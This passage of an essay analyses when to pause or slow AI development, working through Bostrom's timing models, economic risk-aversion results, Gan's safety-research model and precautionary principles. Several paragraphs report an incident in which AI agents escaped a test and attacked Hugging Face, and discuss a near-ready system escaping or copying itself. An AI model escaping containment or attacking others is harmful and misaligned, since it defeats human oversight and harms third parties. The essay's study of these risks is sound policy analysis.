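Which effect is larger depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. At 0, every extra unit is worth the same, and at 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. For a standard family of utility functions, Gollier and his colleagues found that the prospect of learning justifies more caution now only if the coefficient is below 1. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports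 that most estimates are above 1. An irreversible choice still adds a reason for caution, but expecting to know more later doesn't always favour waiting.

### Lost lives are irreversible too

The planner in the wilderness example loses only a year's use of the buildings by waiting, but a pause in AI development could do harm that ending it later wouldn't undo. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligent AI might have saved many of them.

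Extinction and ordinary deaths are both irreversible, so we have to compare them by the number of lives lost. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.76% of the world's population. If AI could prevent all of these deaths, a year's delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points to save as many people now alive, in expectation, as would die because of the delay.

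### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom is well known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, but in this paper he argues for building superintelligence fairly soon. He counts only the interests of people alive today, and compares the choice to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's chance of dying in any year as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the chance that it goes badly, launching gives people more expected years when

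(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the threshold would fall to 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, it would rise to 67%.

Few people who want slower AI want to give it up forever, so Bostrom's models of timing are more relevant. In the basic one, a fixed proportion of people die each year until the launch, and safety research removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year. The best time to wait is

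*t* = (1/*s*) × ln[*x* × (*m*₀ + *s*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *x* is the risk of launching today, *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and *s* is the rate of safety progress. If research removes a fraction *g* of the risk each year, *s* is −ln(1 − *g*). When the expression inside the brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. The table gives the best wait in years for several starting risks and rates of progress.

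| Risk if launched today | 1% of risk removed a year | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 12% | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Very slow progress in safety research makes waiting pointless unless the risk is extreme, and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. Long delays are best only when the risk is high and safety research is useful but slow.

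In the model, if research removes 10% of the risk each year, people should stop waiting once the risk falls to about 19%. Another year of research would then lower the risk by slightly less than 2 percentage points, while about 2.5% of people would die waiting. A 12% risk is already below that threshold, so the best wait is zero.

But an annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for a short delay. Bostrom gets it by spreading 40 years of remaining life evenly, as though a child and a 90-year-old had the same chance of dying this year. At that rate about 200 million people would die each year, more than three times the 62 million implied by his own daily figure. With the actual death rate, people should keep waiting until the risk falls to about 6%. Starting from 12%, that would take six or seven years.

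Bostrom also varies what people care about. Discounting, which gives less weight to years further in the future, makes centuries of extra life less valuable and so favours waiting. But if life after the launch would be much better, an impatient person also wants it sooner, so discounting can favour an earlier launch. The table shows the effect of these changes, and of the actual death rate, when research removes 10% of the risk each year.

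| Assumptions | Stop waiting when the risk reaches | Wait from a 12% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 19% | None |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 15% | None |
| The same discount, and life twice as good after launch | 25% | None |
| Basic model with the actual death rate | 6% | 6 to 7 years |

Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. To allow for this, Bostrom makes each extra year worth less than the one before, using a coefficient of 0.26 from health economics. With that coefficient, a person would accept a bet that doubled their remaining life only if they had at least about a 60% chance of surviving. In the choice between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 93%. In the timing models, the best waits get longer, though rarely by much.

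### When to pause, and how pauses go wrong

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can study it and use it to help with their work. He imagines very rapid gains for weeks or months, fast gains for about another year, and slower ones after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build such a system quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before launching it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

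He also models a pause in which developers test the system. Before the pause, the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, so it averages 50%. By the first test, safety work has cut the average to 40%. The chance of failing the test equals the true risk, so a pass lowers the average to about 24% and a failure raises it to about 64%. Testing adds option value because developers can launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones, which a fixed launch date doesn't allow. The benefit depends on whether they would hold back a system that failed.

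The case for pausing late depends on people being able to stop at the right moment. Rushing to that point could be a serious mistake if a nearly ready system could already escape or copy itself, or if nobody recognised the moment until it had passed. The risk in this model comes mainly from the launch, so we can't use it to judge how dangerous the period before launch is. The July 2026 breach, in which AI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, is a reason to take that danger seriously.

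Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do harm. If it came too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. It could move development to secret projects or less careful countries. An exemption for national security could turn AI research towards weapons. Chips and algorithms could keep improving while development was paused, leading to a sudden and riskier jump when the pause ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

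These harms depend on who pauses. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading company using some of its lead for extra safety work, since that pause ends on its own when a competitor catches up. He worries more about government bans and worldwide prohibitions, which could last too long or require intrusive enforcement. In the running example, a badly run pause has a low or negative *r*. He doesn't estimate how likely these failures are, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

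### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to Bostrom leaving out future people. If humanity could otherwise last a million years, a year's delay would lose about a millionth of that future, and lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would make up for it. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be best if future people count. He says he has left that question for later work, but Häggström thinks he is responsible for what he chooses to publish first.

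Someone who gives no weight to people who might never exist can reject this objection. But many people care whether humanity has a future, even if they think they owe nothing to any particular future person. Bostrom includes people's concern for their living relatives and friends, and argues that the effects roughly cancel out because the young and the old care about each other. The effects don't cancel out in the same way for concern about later generations, who aren't alive now to be saved from old age by an earlier launch.

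Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what people want. He suspects that an ordinary person wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He gives no survey evidence, and people who are old or seriously ill might choose differently. But if he is right, a coefficient of 0.26 badly understates how much people would give up to avoid this gamble.

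Häggström's remaining objection is about consent. Patients choose surgery for themselves, and their operations don't put everyone else's lives at risk. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. That condition is demanding, and a defender of Bostrom could reply that people dying of diseases AI might cure haven't consented to a delay either. Still, the fact that a gamble is good for people on average doesn't by itself give anyone the right to make it for them.

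### How likely are the extra 1,360 years?

The medical benefits are an assumption too. Superintelligent AI might remain under control and still fail to stop ageing, or people might refuse the treatments. Let *b* be the chance that a successful launch brings the long lives Bostrom describes, and suppose that otherwise people still have 40 years left. Launching now is then better than never launching when

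(1 − *x*) × (40 + 1,360*b*) > 40

This condition also lets us apply maxmin expected utility, the rule that judges each option by its lowest expected utility over the set of priors. If the long lives are certain and *x* is at most 12%, launching gives at least 0.88 × 1,400 = 1,232 expected years, compared with 40 for never launching. A 12% upper limit is far too low to reverse the result, even under this cautious rule. The reversal also requires admissible priors on which *b* is below about 0.4%.

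It is hard to say whether such priors are admissible. Nobody has held human ageing at the level of a 20-year-old, so there is no reference class, and a sceptic could put the chance of achieving it at one in a thousand. Someone who dismisses extinction forecasts because nothing like extinction has ever happened to us should be equally suspicious of a confident forecast of 1,400-year lives. A smaller benefit would also need to be much more likely. If a successful launch might add only 20 years, *b* would have to be above 27% when *x* is 12%.

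Doubts about medicine can justify a delay long before they make never launching better than launching now. If *b* is 1% and *x* is 12%, launching now still gives 47 expected years, against 40 for never launching. But in the basic timing model, with research removing 10% of the risk each year, the doubts lower the risk at which people should launch from 19% to about 5%. Getting there from 12% takes more than eight years. When the benefits are uncertain, a delay does less harm on average, because the people who die during it were less likely to be saved.

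### When the benefit is wealth

Growiec and Prettner count faster economic growth as the benefit of advanced AI, and reach almost the opposite conclusion. They imagine a planner who can either keep humans in charge, with growth of 1.75% a year and no danger from AI, or let AI run the economy. Under AI control, growth rises to as much as 40% a year, but there is some chance that the AI has the wrong goals and everyone dies immediately. The table shows the highest chance of extinction the planner would accept, with the future discounted at 3% a year.

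| Coefficient of relative risk aversion | Growth of 5% with AI | Growth of 30% with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40% | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 9% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.11% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0005% | 0.0012% |

(The text of the paper gives the 0.28% as 0.0028%, apparently by reading a probability as a percentage.)

The answer changes so much around 1 because, when the coefficient is above 1, no amount of consumption can raise utility past a fixed ceiling. People already close to the ceiling gain very little from becoming a thousand times richer, but they still lose everything if they die. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 and conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They add that when nobody can eliminate the risk, the planner may do better not to develop such AI at all.

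Their tiny percentages also depend on how close to the ceiling people are today. In their model, life has no value once consumption falls to a bare minimum. The published figures fit only if people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which seems far too high. If people consumed 25 times the minimum, with a coefficient of 1.5 and growth of 30%, the same equations would give an acceptable risk of about 13%. That is slightly above the top of the range in the running example, while the published figures are well below most experts' estimates.

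That still leaves a wide gap between 13% and Bostrom's 97%. A longer life gives people more years to enjoy, while higher consumption improves each year by amounts that soon become small. Bostrom also uses a coefficient of 0.26 for years of life, far below the 1.5 that Growiec and Prettner use for consumption. He cites a 2024 finding by the economist Charles Jones that people should accept much more risk if AI also reduces deaths. So the disagreement is largely about whether AI would give people longer lives or just richer ones. Both estimates come from comparisons with a world without such AI, so we can't use them to work out how long a temporary delay should be.

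### How productive is safety research?

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) looks more closely at what a delay would achieve. He models the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything. His main numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgements rather than measurements. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control.

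A regulator in the model promises to keep the danger in any month below a ceiling, about 1.6% for each of three companies. It also promises that no stage of development will come more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't catch up. In the main scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger. If research is less than 57% as productive as that, no policy can keep both promises.

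One policy works if research is at least 69% as productive. Developers put all their computing power into safety for a year, then follow their original development schedule a year late. Computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, so the schedule takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. Even at 69% productivity, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years and get no service for the first two and a half years.

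Gan doesn't combine risk and lost services into a single utility, so his results don't show whether the trade is worthwhile. But they can suggest values for *r*. In a milder version, developers pause capability research for a year at the start and move its computing power to safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 15%. If the initial risk were 12% and the danger fell in the same proportion, the pause would avert about 88% of catastrophes, above the 73% needed to justify a slowdown with large drawbacks in the running example. If safety research were only about 60% as productive, the pause would fall just short of that threshold.

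Gan's inputs also support a longer delay than Bostrom's slogan might suggest. If each month of delay removes 8.3% of the remaining danger, a year removes about 64%. With that rate and a starting risk of 75%, Bostrom's basic formula gives a wait of more than three years, well beyond the 12 months available to Gan's regulator.

Slowing down can also increase the danger. Gan separates the danger of taking each step towards more capable AI from the danger of having a capable system running. A slower pace doesn't change the danger of each step, but it prolongs the danger from the running system. If safety research achieved nothing, reserving most computing power for customers and safety work would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. If the research works and safety work stays at its usual level, an extra month at the start of the 18 months lowers the total danger. An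 extra month after about month 16 raises the total, because the system is already dangerous and little development remains for new safety knowledge to make safer.

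## When does a precautionary principle apply, and does AI qualify?

Gan's regulator can promise to keep the danger below a ceiling because his model includes a figure for that danger. Real regulators have no such figure for AI, and some people think they should instead use a **precautionary principle**, which allows or requires protection against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. Its many versions differ on when to act and what to do.

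The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that the versions of the precautionary principle each specify how serious the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what response follows. For example, a council might close a footbridge whenever an inspector finds a crack. The harm is a collapse, the evidence is the crack, and the response is closure. The council could be more cautious by also closing the bridge for rust, or less cautious by limiting how many people cross at once instead of closing it.

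### No excuse, or a burden of proof

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed on a weak version of the precautionary principle: where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. Officials still have to compare costs and benefits. A follower of Savage could accept this version, since nobody needs certainty to act on a 12% chance. It defeats the argument that governments should ignore the danger from AI until somebody proves it, but not the argument that a slowdown would cost too much.

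Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the precautionary principle is now a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction by AI. They admit that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact legal content. Even if their argument is right, a state might meet the obligation with safety rules that don't slow AI development.

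Stronger versions treat uncertainty as a reason to act, and the strongest put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Under the United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature, an activity shouldn't proceed if nobody fully understands the harm it might do. Sunstein's *Precautions & nature* sums up the idea as "Until safety is established, be cautious", though Sunstein thinks the strongest versions are incoherent because precautions can create dangers too. Many countries already place this burden of proof on drug companies, which have to show that a new drug is safe before selling it.

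The burden of proof can decide the matter when the evidence is poor. In the running example, slowing is better if the chance that AI is not controllable is above 9.1%, and the evidence supports anything from 0.4% to 12%. Neither side can prove its case, so development continues if critics have to show that the chance is above 9.1%, and slows if developers have to show that it is below. People therefore need an argument for where the burden belongs. One argument for putting it on critics is that people should be free to act until somebody shows that they are doing harm, and one for putting it on developers is that a company that profits from a technology should pay to test it.

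### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner looked for a version that would require action without forbidding everything risky. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), he built one from the work of John Rawls, the political philosopher. Rawls had asked in 1971 which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, and he argued that they would use maximin, judging each option by its worst outcome. He didn't think maximin was a good rule in general. He thought it was plausible when three conditions hold together:

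- The choosers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care very little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Gardiner's core principle is to take precautions against the worst case when all three conditions are met. He illustrates it with a choice between option A, where you either receive $100 or get shot, and option B, where you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, B is the sensible choice, because an extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot. But if you knew the chance of being shot was one in ten million, you might choose A. And if A's prize were $10 million, many people would at least want to find out the odds before turning it down.

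Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic. Otherwise the principle would require precautions against any imaginable disaster. He thought climate change and genetically modified crops both met his conditions. Sunstein has since remarked that the crop example looks badly out of date, which is a reason to be careful about concluding that AI meets Gardiner's conditions.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's principle fits our intuitions about the standard cases, and suggests that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation fit those intuitions better. It also denies that such practices can be ranked from weak to strong. The paper may be right about precaution in general, but Gardiner's conditions are still a useful test for AI because each can fail separately.

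### Does AI meet the conditions?

People clearly could hardly accept extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI systems. Whether slowing AI could also lead to such an outcome is a separate problem for all worst-case reasoning.

It is less clear that reliable probabilities are missing. Sunstein separates pure Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can say anything about the odds, from bounded uncertainty, in which people can defend a range. Someone who accepts the range from 0.4% to 12% knows more about the odds than Rawls's choosers do, and has a reason to use maxmin expected utility instead of maximin. Sunstein seems to think AI is closer to the pure case. He asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for an answer.

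Not knowing the probabilities may also matter less than Rawls thought. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) that precaution has a better foundation in risk-avoidance, the view that people should give more weight to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are precise. You can test which view you hold by imagining someone proved that the chance of uncontrollable AI is exactly 6.2%. In the running example, expected utility then favours proceeding. If you would still want to slow down, your reason doesn't depend on the odds being unknown.

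Gardiner doesn't say how likely a threat must be to count as realistic, and the choice of threshold could decide whether AI qualifies. If the threshold were 1%, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% from 2022 would fall short and the AI experts' median of 3% would pass. Gardiner's principle, like the maximin rule in Tokson's case for regulating AI, was meant to work without probabilities but needs at least a rough one before it can be applied. Loss of control seems realistic enough to me, because AI agents have already escaped from a test and attacked another company. But that is a judgement about likelihood, and someone who puts the chance below 0.01% won't share it.

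### Caring little for the gains

Rawls's condition about gains is the hardest for AI to meet, because supporters of AI expect enormous gains. How far AI falls short of it depends on whether the precaution is a delay or a permanent ban. In the running example, life with neither advanced AI nor a catastrophe has a utility of 0, so a ban is worth 0 whether or not AI would have been controllable.

| | AI is controllable | AI is not controllable | Better than proceeding if the chance of uncontrollable AI is above |
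|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −200 | – |
| Slow | 80 | 0 | 9.1% |
| Ban permanently | 0 | 0 | 33% |

If AI is controllable, slowing it gives up a fifth of the benefit and a ban gives up all of it. The philosopher Jon Elster defended worst-case reasoning about nuclear power for cases in which the options have the same best outcome. Unlike a ban, a delay comes close to meeting this condition, because a country that slows down can still end up with safe, advanced AI a few years later.

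A short delay can still be harmful if AI would soon have saved many of the people who die during it. A fifty-year delay would be longer than the average remaining life of people now alive. So whether people meet the condition of caring little about the gains depends on what they expect the gains to be. If AI would mainly make rich people richer, Growiec and Prettner's results suggest that it is worth giving up a lot of that wealth for a little safety. If AI would bring the long lives that Bostrom describes, the condition fails even for many delays.

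If a delay could fail to prevent the catastrophe, its worst outcome is −200, the same as for proceeding. The worst outcome of a ban is still 0, so maximin favours the ban, even though a delay best fits Rawls's condition about gains. Someone who prefers the delay is accepting some extra danger in return for the benefits of AI.

### Sunstein's defence of maximin

In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), Sunstein criticised the principle but thought that citizens should adopt an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for catastrophes to which nobody can assign probabilities. In a later article on regulation under Knightian uncertainty, he used AI as one of his examples and considered four objections to using maximin in such cases.

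One objection is that the argument is trivial, because people should obviously pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. Sunstein largely accepts this. Real precautions usually require giving up a lot, and he says that eliminating the worst cases for AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Supporters of maximin therefore have to defend it in cases where people do care about what they give up.

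Economists objected to Rawls that only an infinitely risk-averse person would use maximin, since anyone else would accept a tiny chance of a bad outcome for a large enough gain. Sunstein replies that this assumes people know the chance is tiny, which they don't under pure uncertainty. But he grants that the objection can work when uncertainty is confined to a range of low probabilities, such as 0.02% to 0.05%. The range in the running example goes up to 12%, which is too high to dismiss this way.

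Milton Friedman, following Savage, denied any real difference between risk and uncertainty, because we can treat people as if they gave every event a probability. Sunstein answers that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that this doesn't show that the dogs know the odds.

The objection Sunstein takes most seriously is that pure uncertainty is rare, since regulators can usually find probabilities, or at least a fairly narrow range. He mostly agrees, but he thinks that exotic cases do arise and that we are living with some of them.

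He concludes that maximin makes most sense for regulators when the options' worst cases differ greatly, their best cases don't, and following the rule doesn't cost too much. Suppose that allowing a new technology could bring gains of $2 billion a year or losses of $10 million, and nobody knows the odds. Maximin would ban it to avoid a possible $10 million loss, which seems foolish. A country that followed maximin everywhere could also spend everything it had on preventing a few unlikely catastrophes and have nothing left for hazards that were almost certain to happen.

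In the running example, slowing AI fits this description fairly well because the worst cases are 200 apart and the best cases are 20 apart. A ban fits much less well because there the best cases are 100 apart.

A critic could say that this balancing brings probabilities back in. Someone who prefers slowing AI to proceeding, and proceeding to a permanent ban, is choosing as if the chance of uncontrollable AI were between 9.1% and 33%. Sunstein would presumably answer that such people are no more committed to those figures than his Labradors are. That is a fair reply about what they believe, but the critic could still ask a government that makes this choice why it isn't acting as if the chance were 3%, and "we don't know the chance" wouldn't be a complete answer.

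### Is precaution consistent with other good rules?

In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2006) argues that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. He lists criteria that a good decision rule should satisfy and proves that precautionary rules conflict with them.

One of the rules he considers is to choose whichever option is less likely to lead to a catastrophe, and to treat the options as equally good if the chances are the same. One of his criteria is that, other things being equal, it is better for a bad outcome to be less likely. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves that these two conflict, using a case with the same structure as this one:

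| | 90% chance | 8% chance | 2% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | No catastrophe | A tenth of humanity dies | Everyone dies |
| Policy B | No catastrophe | Everyone dies | A tenth of humanity dies |

Policies A and B both have a 10% chance of catastrophe, so the precautionary rule treats them as equally good. But B swaps the probabilities of A's two possible catastrophes, which makes the worse one more likely. A is therefore better by Peterson's criterion, so nobody can consistently accept both the rule and the criterion.

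Stewart admits that when the chances of catastrophe are equal, a supporter of precaution might compare how bad the catastrophes are rather than call it a tie. But this doesn't help much if the rule still requires the option with the lower chance whenever the chances differ. Suppose the chance that a tenth of humanity dies under A rises from 8% to 8.1%. A now has a 10.1% chance of catastrophe and B has 10%, so the rule requires B, even though B is four times as likely to kill everyone.

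Peterson's other theorem concerns a much weaker rule. It applies only when the possible catastrophes are equally bad, none of them is negligibly unlikely, and one option is sufficiently more likely to cause one. It then forbids the more dangerous option. Suppose that one extra percentage point counts as "sufficiently more likely", and compare these two policies:

| | Extinction | Nothing changes | Most cancers become curable |
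|---|---|---|---|
| Policy C | 1% | 90% | 9% |
| Policy D | 2% | 8% | 90% |

The weak rule forbids D. The rule conflicts with what Peterson calls the Archimedean condition, roughly that a big enough improvement in the ordinary outcomes can make up for some increase in the chance of catastrophe. Anyone who thinks D is acceptable, or would be if the benefit were larger, has to give up the rule.

The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied in *Is the Precautionary Principle really incoherent?* (2017) that Peterson's treatment of uncertainty isn't general enough, that the Archimedean condition assumes people can compare fatal outcomes with ordinary ones, and that Peterson hadn't stated the precautionary principle adequately. He also argued that the Archimedean condition belongs to cost–benefit analysis, which the principle is supposed to replace in some cases. Someone who never accepted the condition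 isn't incoherent for violating it. This is a good reply to the charge of incoherence, but a supporter of precaution still has to reject D however large the benefit is.

Peterson assumed that people can rank all events by likelihood and all options by preference. Stewart drops both assumptions to allow for deep uncertainty and values that people can't compare, and shows that the conflicts remain. In his version, people may be unable to say which of two events is likelier, and they only have to say which options they would find acceptable in a given choice. For the weaker rule, a single pair of options like C and D in which the more dangerous one is acceptable is enough to create a conflict.

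A supporter of the precautionary principle could try to avoid extreme results by ignoring very small increases in danger, or by allowing any increase that leaves the total danger low. Orri Stefánsson argues in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2019) that each of these exceptions violates a different condition that any good rule for choosing between risky policies should satisfy. Without either exception, even a tiny increase in danger could outweigh any benefit.

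Gardiner's principle seems to avoid most of this because it applies only when people care little about the gains, so there is hardly anything to trade against the danger. It therefore doesn't apply to choices like the one between C and D. If advanced AI would cure most cancers, the principle probably doesn't apply to the choice about AI either.

### Trade-offs first or catastrophe first?

Stewart suggests combining ordinary trade-offs with precaution in two steps. The decision-maker first discards every option that doesn't have the highest expected utility on at least one admissible prior, then uses maxmin expected utility to choose from the rest. In the running example, proceeding is best at 0.4% and slowing is best at 12%, so both remain. A ban is never best, so it is discarded. The maxmin rule then selects slowing, because its lowest expected utility is 70.4 and that of proceeding is 64.

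This holds only if a slowdown is likely to work. If it had only an even chance of averting the catastrophe, its expected utility at 12% would be 58.4. It would then not be best on any admissible prior, so it would be ruled out too, and the country should proceed.

Stewart contrasts this with a proposal by Paul Bartha and his co-authors that people should avoid catastrophe first and maximise expected utility second. If a slowdown had any chance of failing and a ban had none, their order would favour the ban, whatever its drawbacks. People who want to slow AI but not stop it have a reason to prefer Stewart's order, because it has them use caution only to choose among options that are reasonable on some estimate of the odds.

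### Two proposals for AI

Two public appeals about AI can be read as precautionary rules of very different strengths. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, released by the non-profit Future of Life Institute on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would far outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. More than 50,000 people signed it (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter 65*). In "Pacing the Frontier", a letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies call for the United States government to help build the tools for slowing AI down, in case that becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

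| | Statement on Superintelligence | Pacing the Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Companies aim to build superintelligence, which might cause serious harm | For building the tools, a "real risk" of losing control; for a slowdown, none stated |
| Response | A prohibition | Tools for a possible slowdown |
| Burden of proof | On those who want to build superintelligence | Not stated; in practice, on those who later want a slowdown |
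| Condition for resuming | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support | None, because nothing stops |

Like the World Charter for Nature, the Statement puts the burden of proof on developers. The prohibition applies even if nobody has shown that superintelligence is likely to be dangerous. It would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supported going ahead.

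Supporters of the proposed prohibition on superintelligence disagree about how much it asks for. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Either description could turn out to be right, because the prohibition will only have been a delay if researchers soon agree that they can control superintelligence, but it could last indefinitely if they keep disagreeing as widely as they do now.

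Supporters try to meet Rawls's condition about gains by limiting what they would prohibit. Hardin reports that they want companies to keep developing controllable AI tools for health, energy and education. If these tools would provide most of the benefits, people could reasonably care little about the rest. But it is hard to know whether the tools would provide that much. Bostrom's case for superintelligence rests on the hope that it would stop ageing, which narrower tools might not do.

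In practice, a prohibition could also reach well beyond superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe one led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would forbid training any AI system using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many. People could keep using existing systems, but the halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and create some openings for authoritarian governments.

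They think these drawbacks are justified because even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. This argument relies on a probability, so it doesn't need a precautionary principle. With the utilities in the running example, proceeding is worse than a permanent ban only if the chance is above 33%. At 10%, a ban would be better only if the catastrophe were more than nine times as bad as controllable AI would be good. Someone who cares about future generations might easily accept that, but someone who counts only people alive today, and expects AI to give them much longer lives, might not.

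The employees' letter is much closer to the Rio Declaration. Its signatories say that it is hard to predict how much automating AI research will speed up progress, and they don't treat this as a reason to delay preparing. The government would gain the option to slow down, and the country would give up very little for it. Suppose preparing means giving up 1 unit in the running example, and it allows the country to slow down in time if it gets a clear warning that AI is not controllable. If the chance of uncontrollable AI is 6.2%, preparing is worthwhile when the chance of such a warning is at least 8%. At 2.2%, the chance of a warning has to be at least about 23%, and at 0.4% preparing is never worthwhile. So many people who would proceed at full speed today still have a reason to support the letter.

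The signatories want an international effort because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

But the option has value only if people are willing to use it, and the letter doesn't say what would justify a slowdown. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a newsletter post that supports the letter, argues that this vagueness helped attract signatures from people with different views of the danger. It also quotes a critic, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the letter understates the danger. He says that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would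 close it immediately. The letter came out a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The signatories still didn't ask anyone to slow down, so they apparently didn't consider that attack a sufficient warning.

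## Does worst-case reasoning also forbid slowing AI?

In the running example, slowing is the cautious choice because its worst outcome is 0 and the worst outcome of proceeding is −200. But a slowdown might also cause a catastrophe, for example by letting a less careful country build advanced AI first. A rule against risking catastrophe would then count against both options.

### Risks on every side

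Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this problem affects precaution in general. Every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a principle that forbids risky choices forbids all of them. He wrote that the principle "forbids the very steps that it requires" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Freeman Essay 141*, 2018).

Sunstein had already set out the argument at length in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He argues against strong versions of the principle, which require strict regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even when the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He grants that the risk must be scientifically plausible, so his objection doesn't depend on absurd dangers.

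Precautions can do harm by withholding a benefit. Long trials protect patients from bad drugs, but other patients die while they wait for good ones. Precautions can also replace one danger with another. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. If a strict limit on arsenic makes tap water too expensive to supply, people may dig private wells that contain even more arsenic.

Sunstein's main objection to the precautionary principle is that it gives no guidance. Critics often complain that it would bankrupt any country that followed it, but he argues that poverty is dangerous too, so the principle would also require precautions against poverty. People think the principle gives guidance because they look at one hazard at a time, usually a new and vivid one, and pay less attention to the benefits they would lose. With AI, this mistake can favour either side. Someone focused on machines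 taking over may overlook the patients AI could help, while someone focused on China winning an AI race may overlook the risk of a takeover.

### What could go wrong with a slowdown

The most common warning against slowing AI is about rivals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Its evidence was that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Even Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, think an American pause might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. This is decent evidence that a rival would carry on, but it doesn't show that the rival would be less careful, which matters if the fear is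 losing control of AI rather than losing power to a rival.

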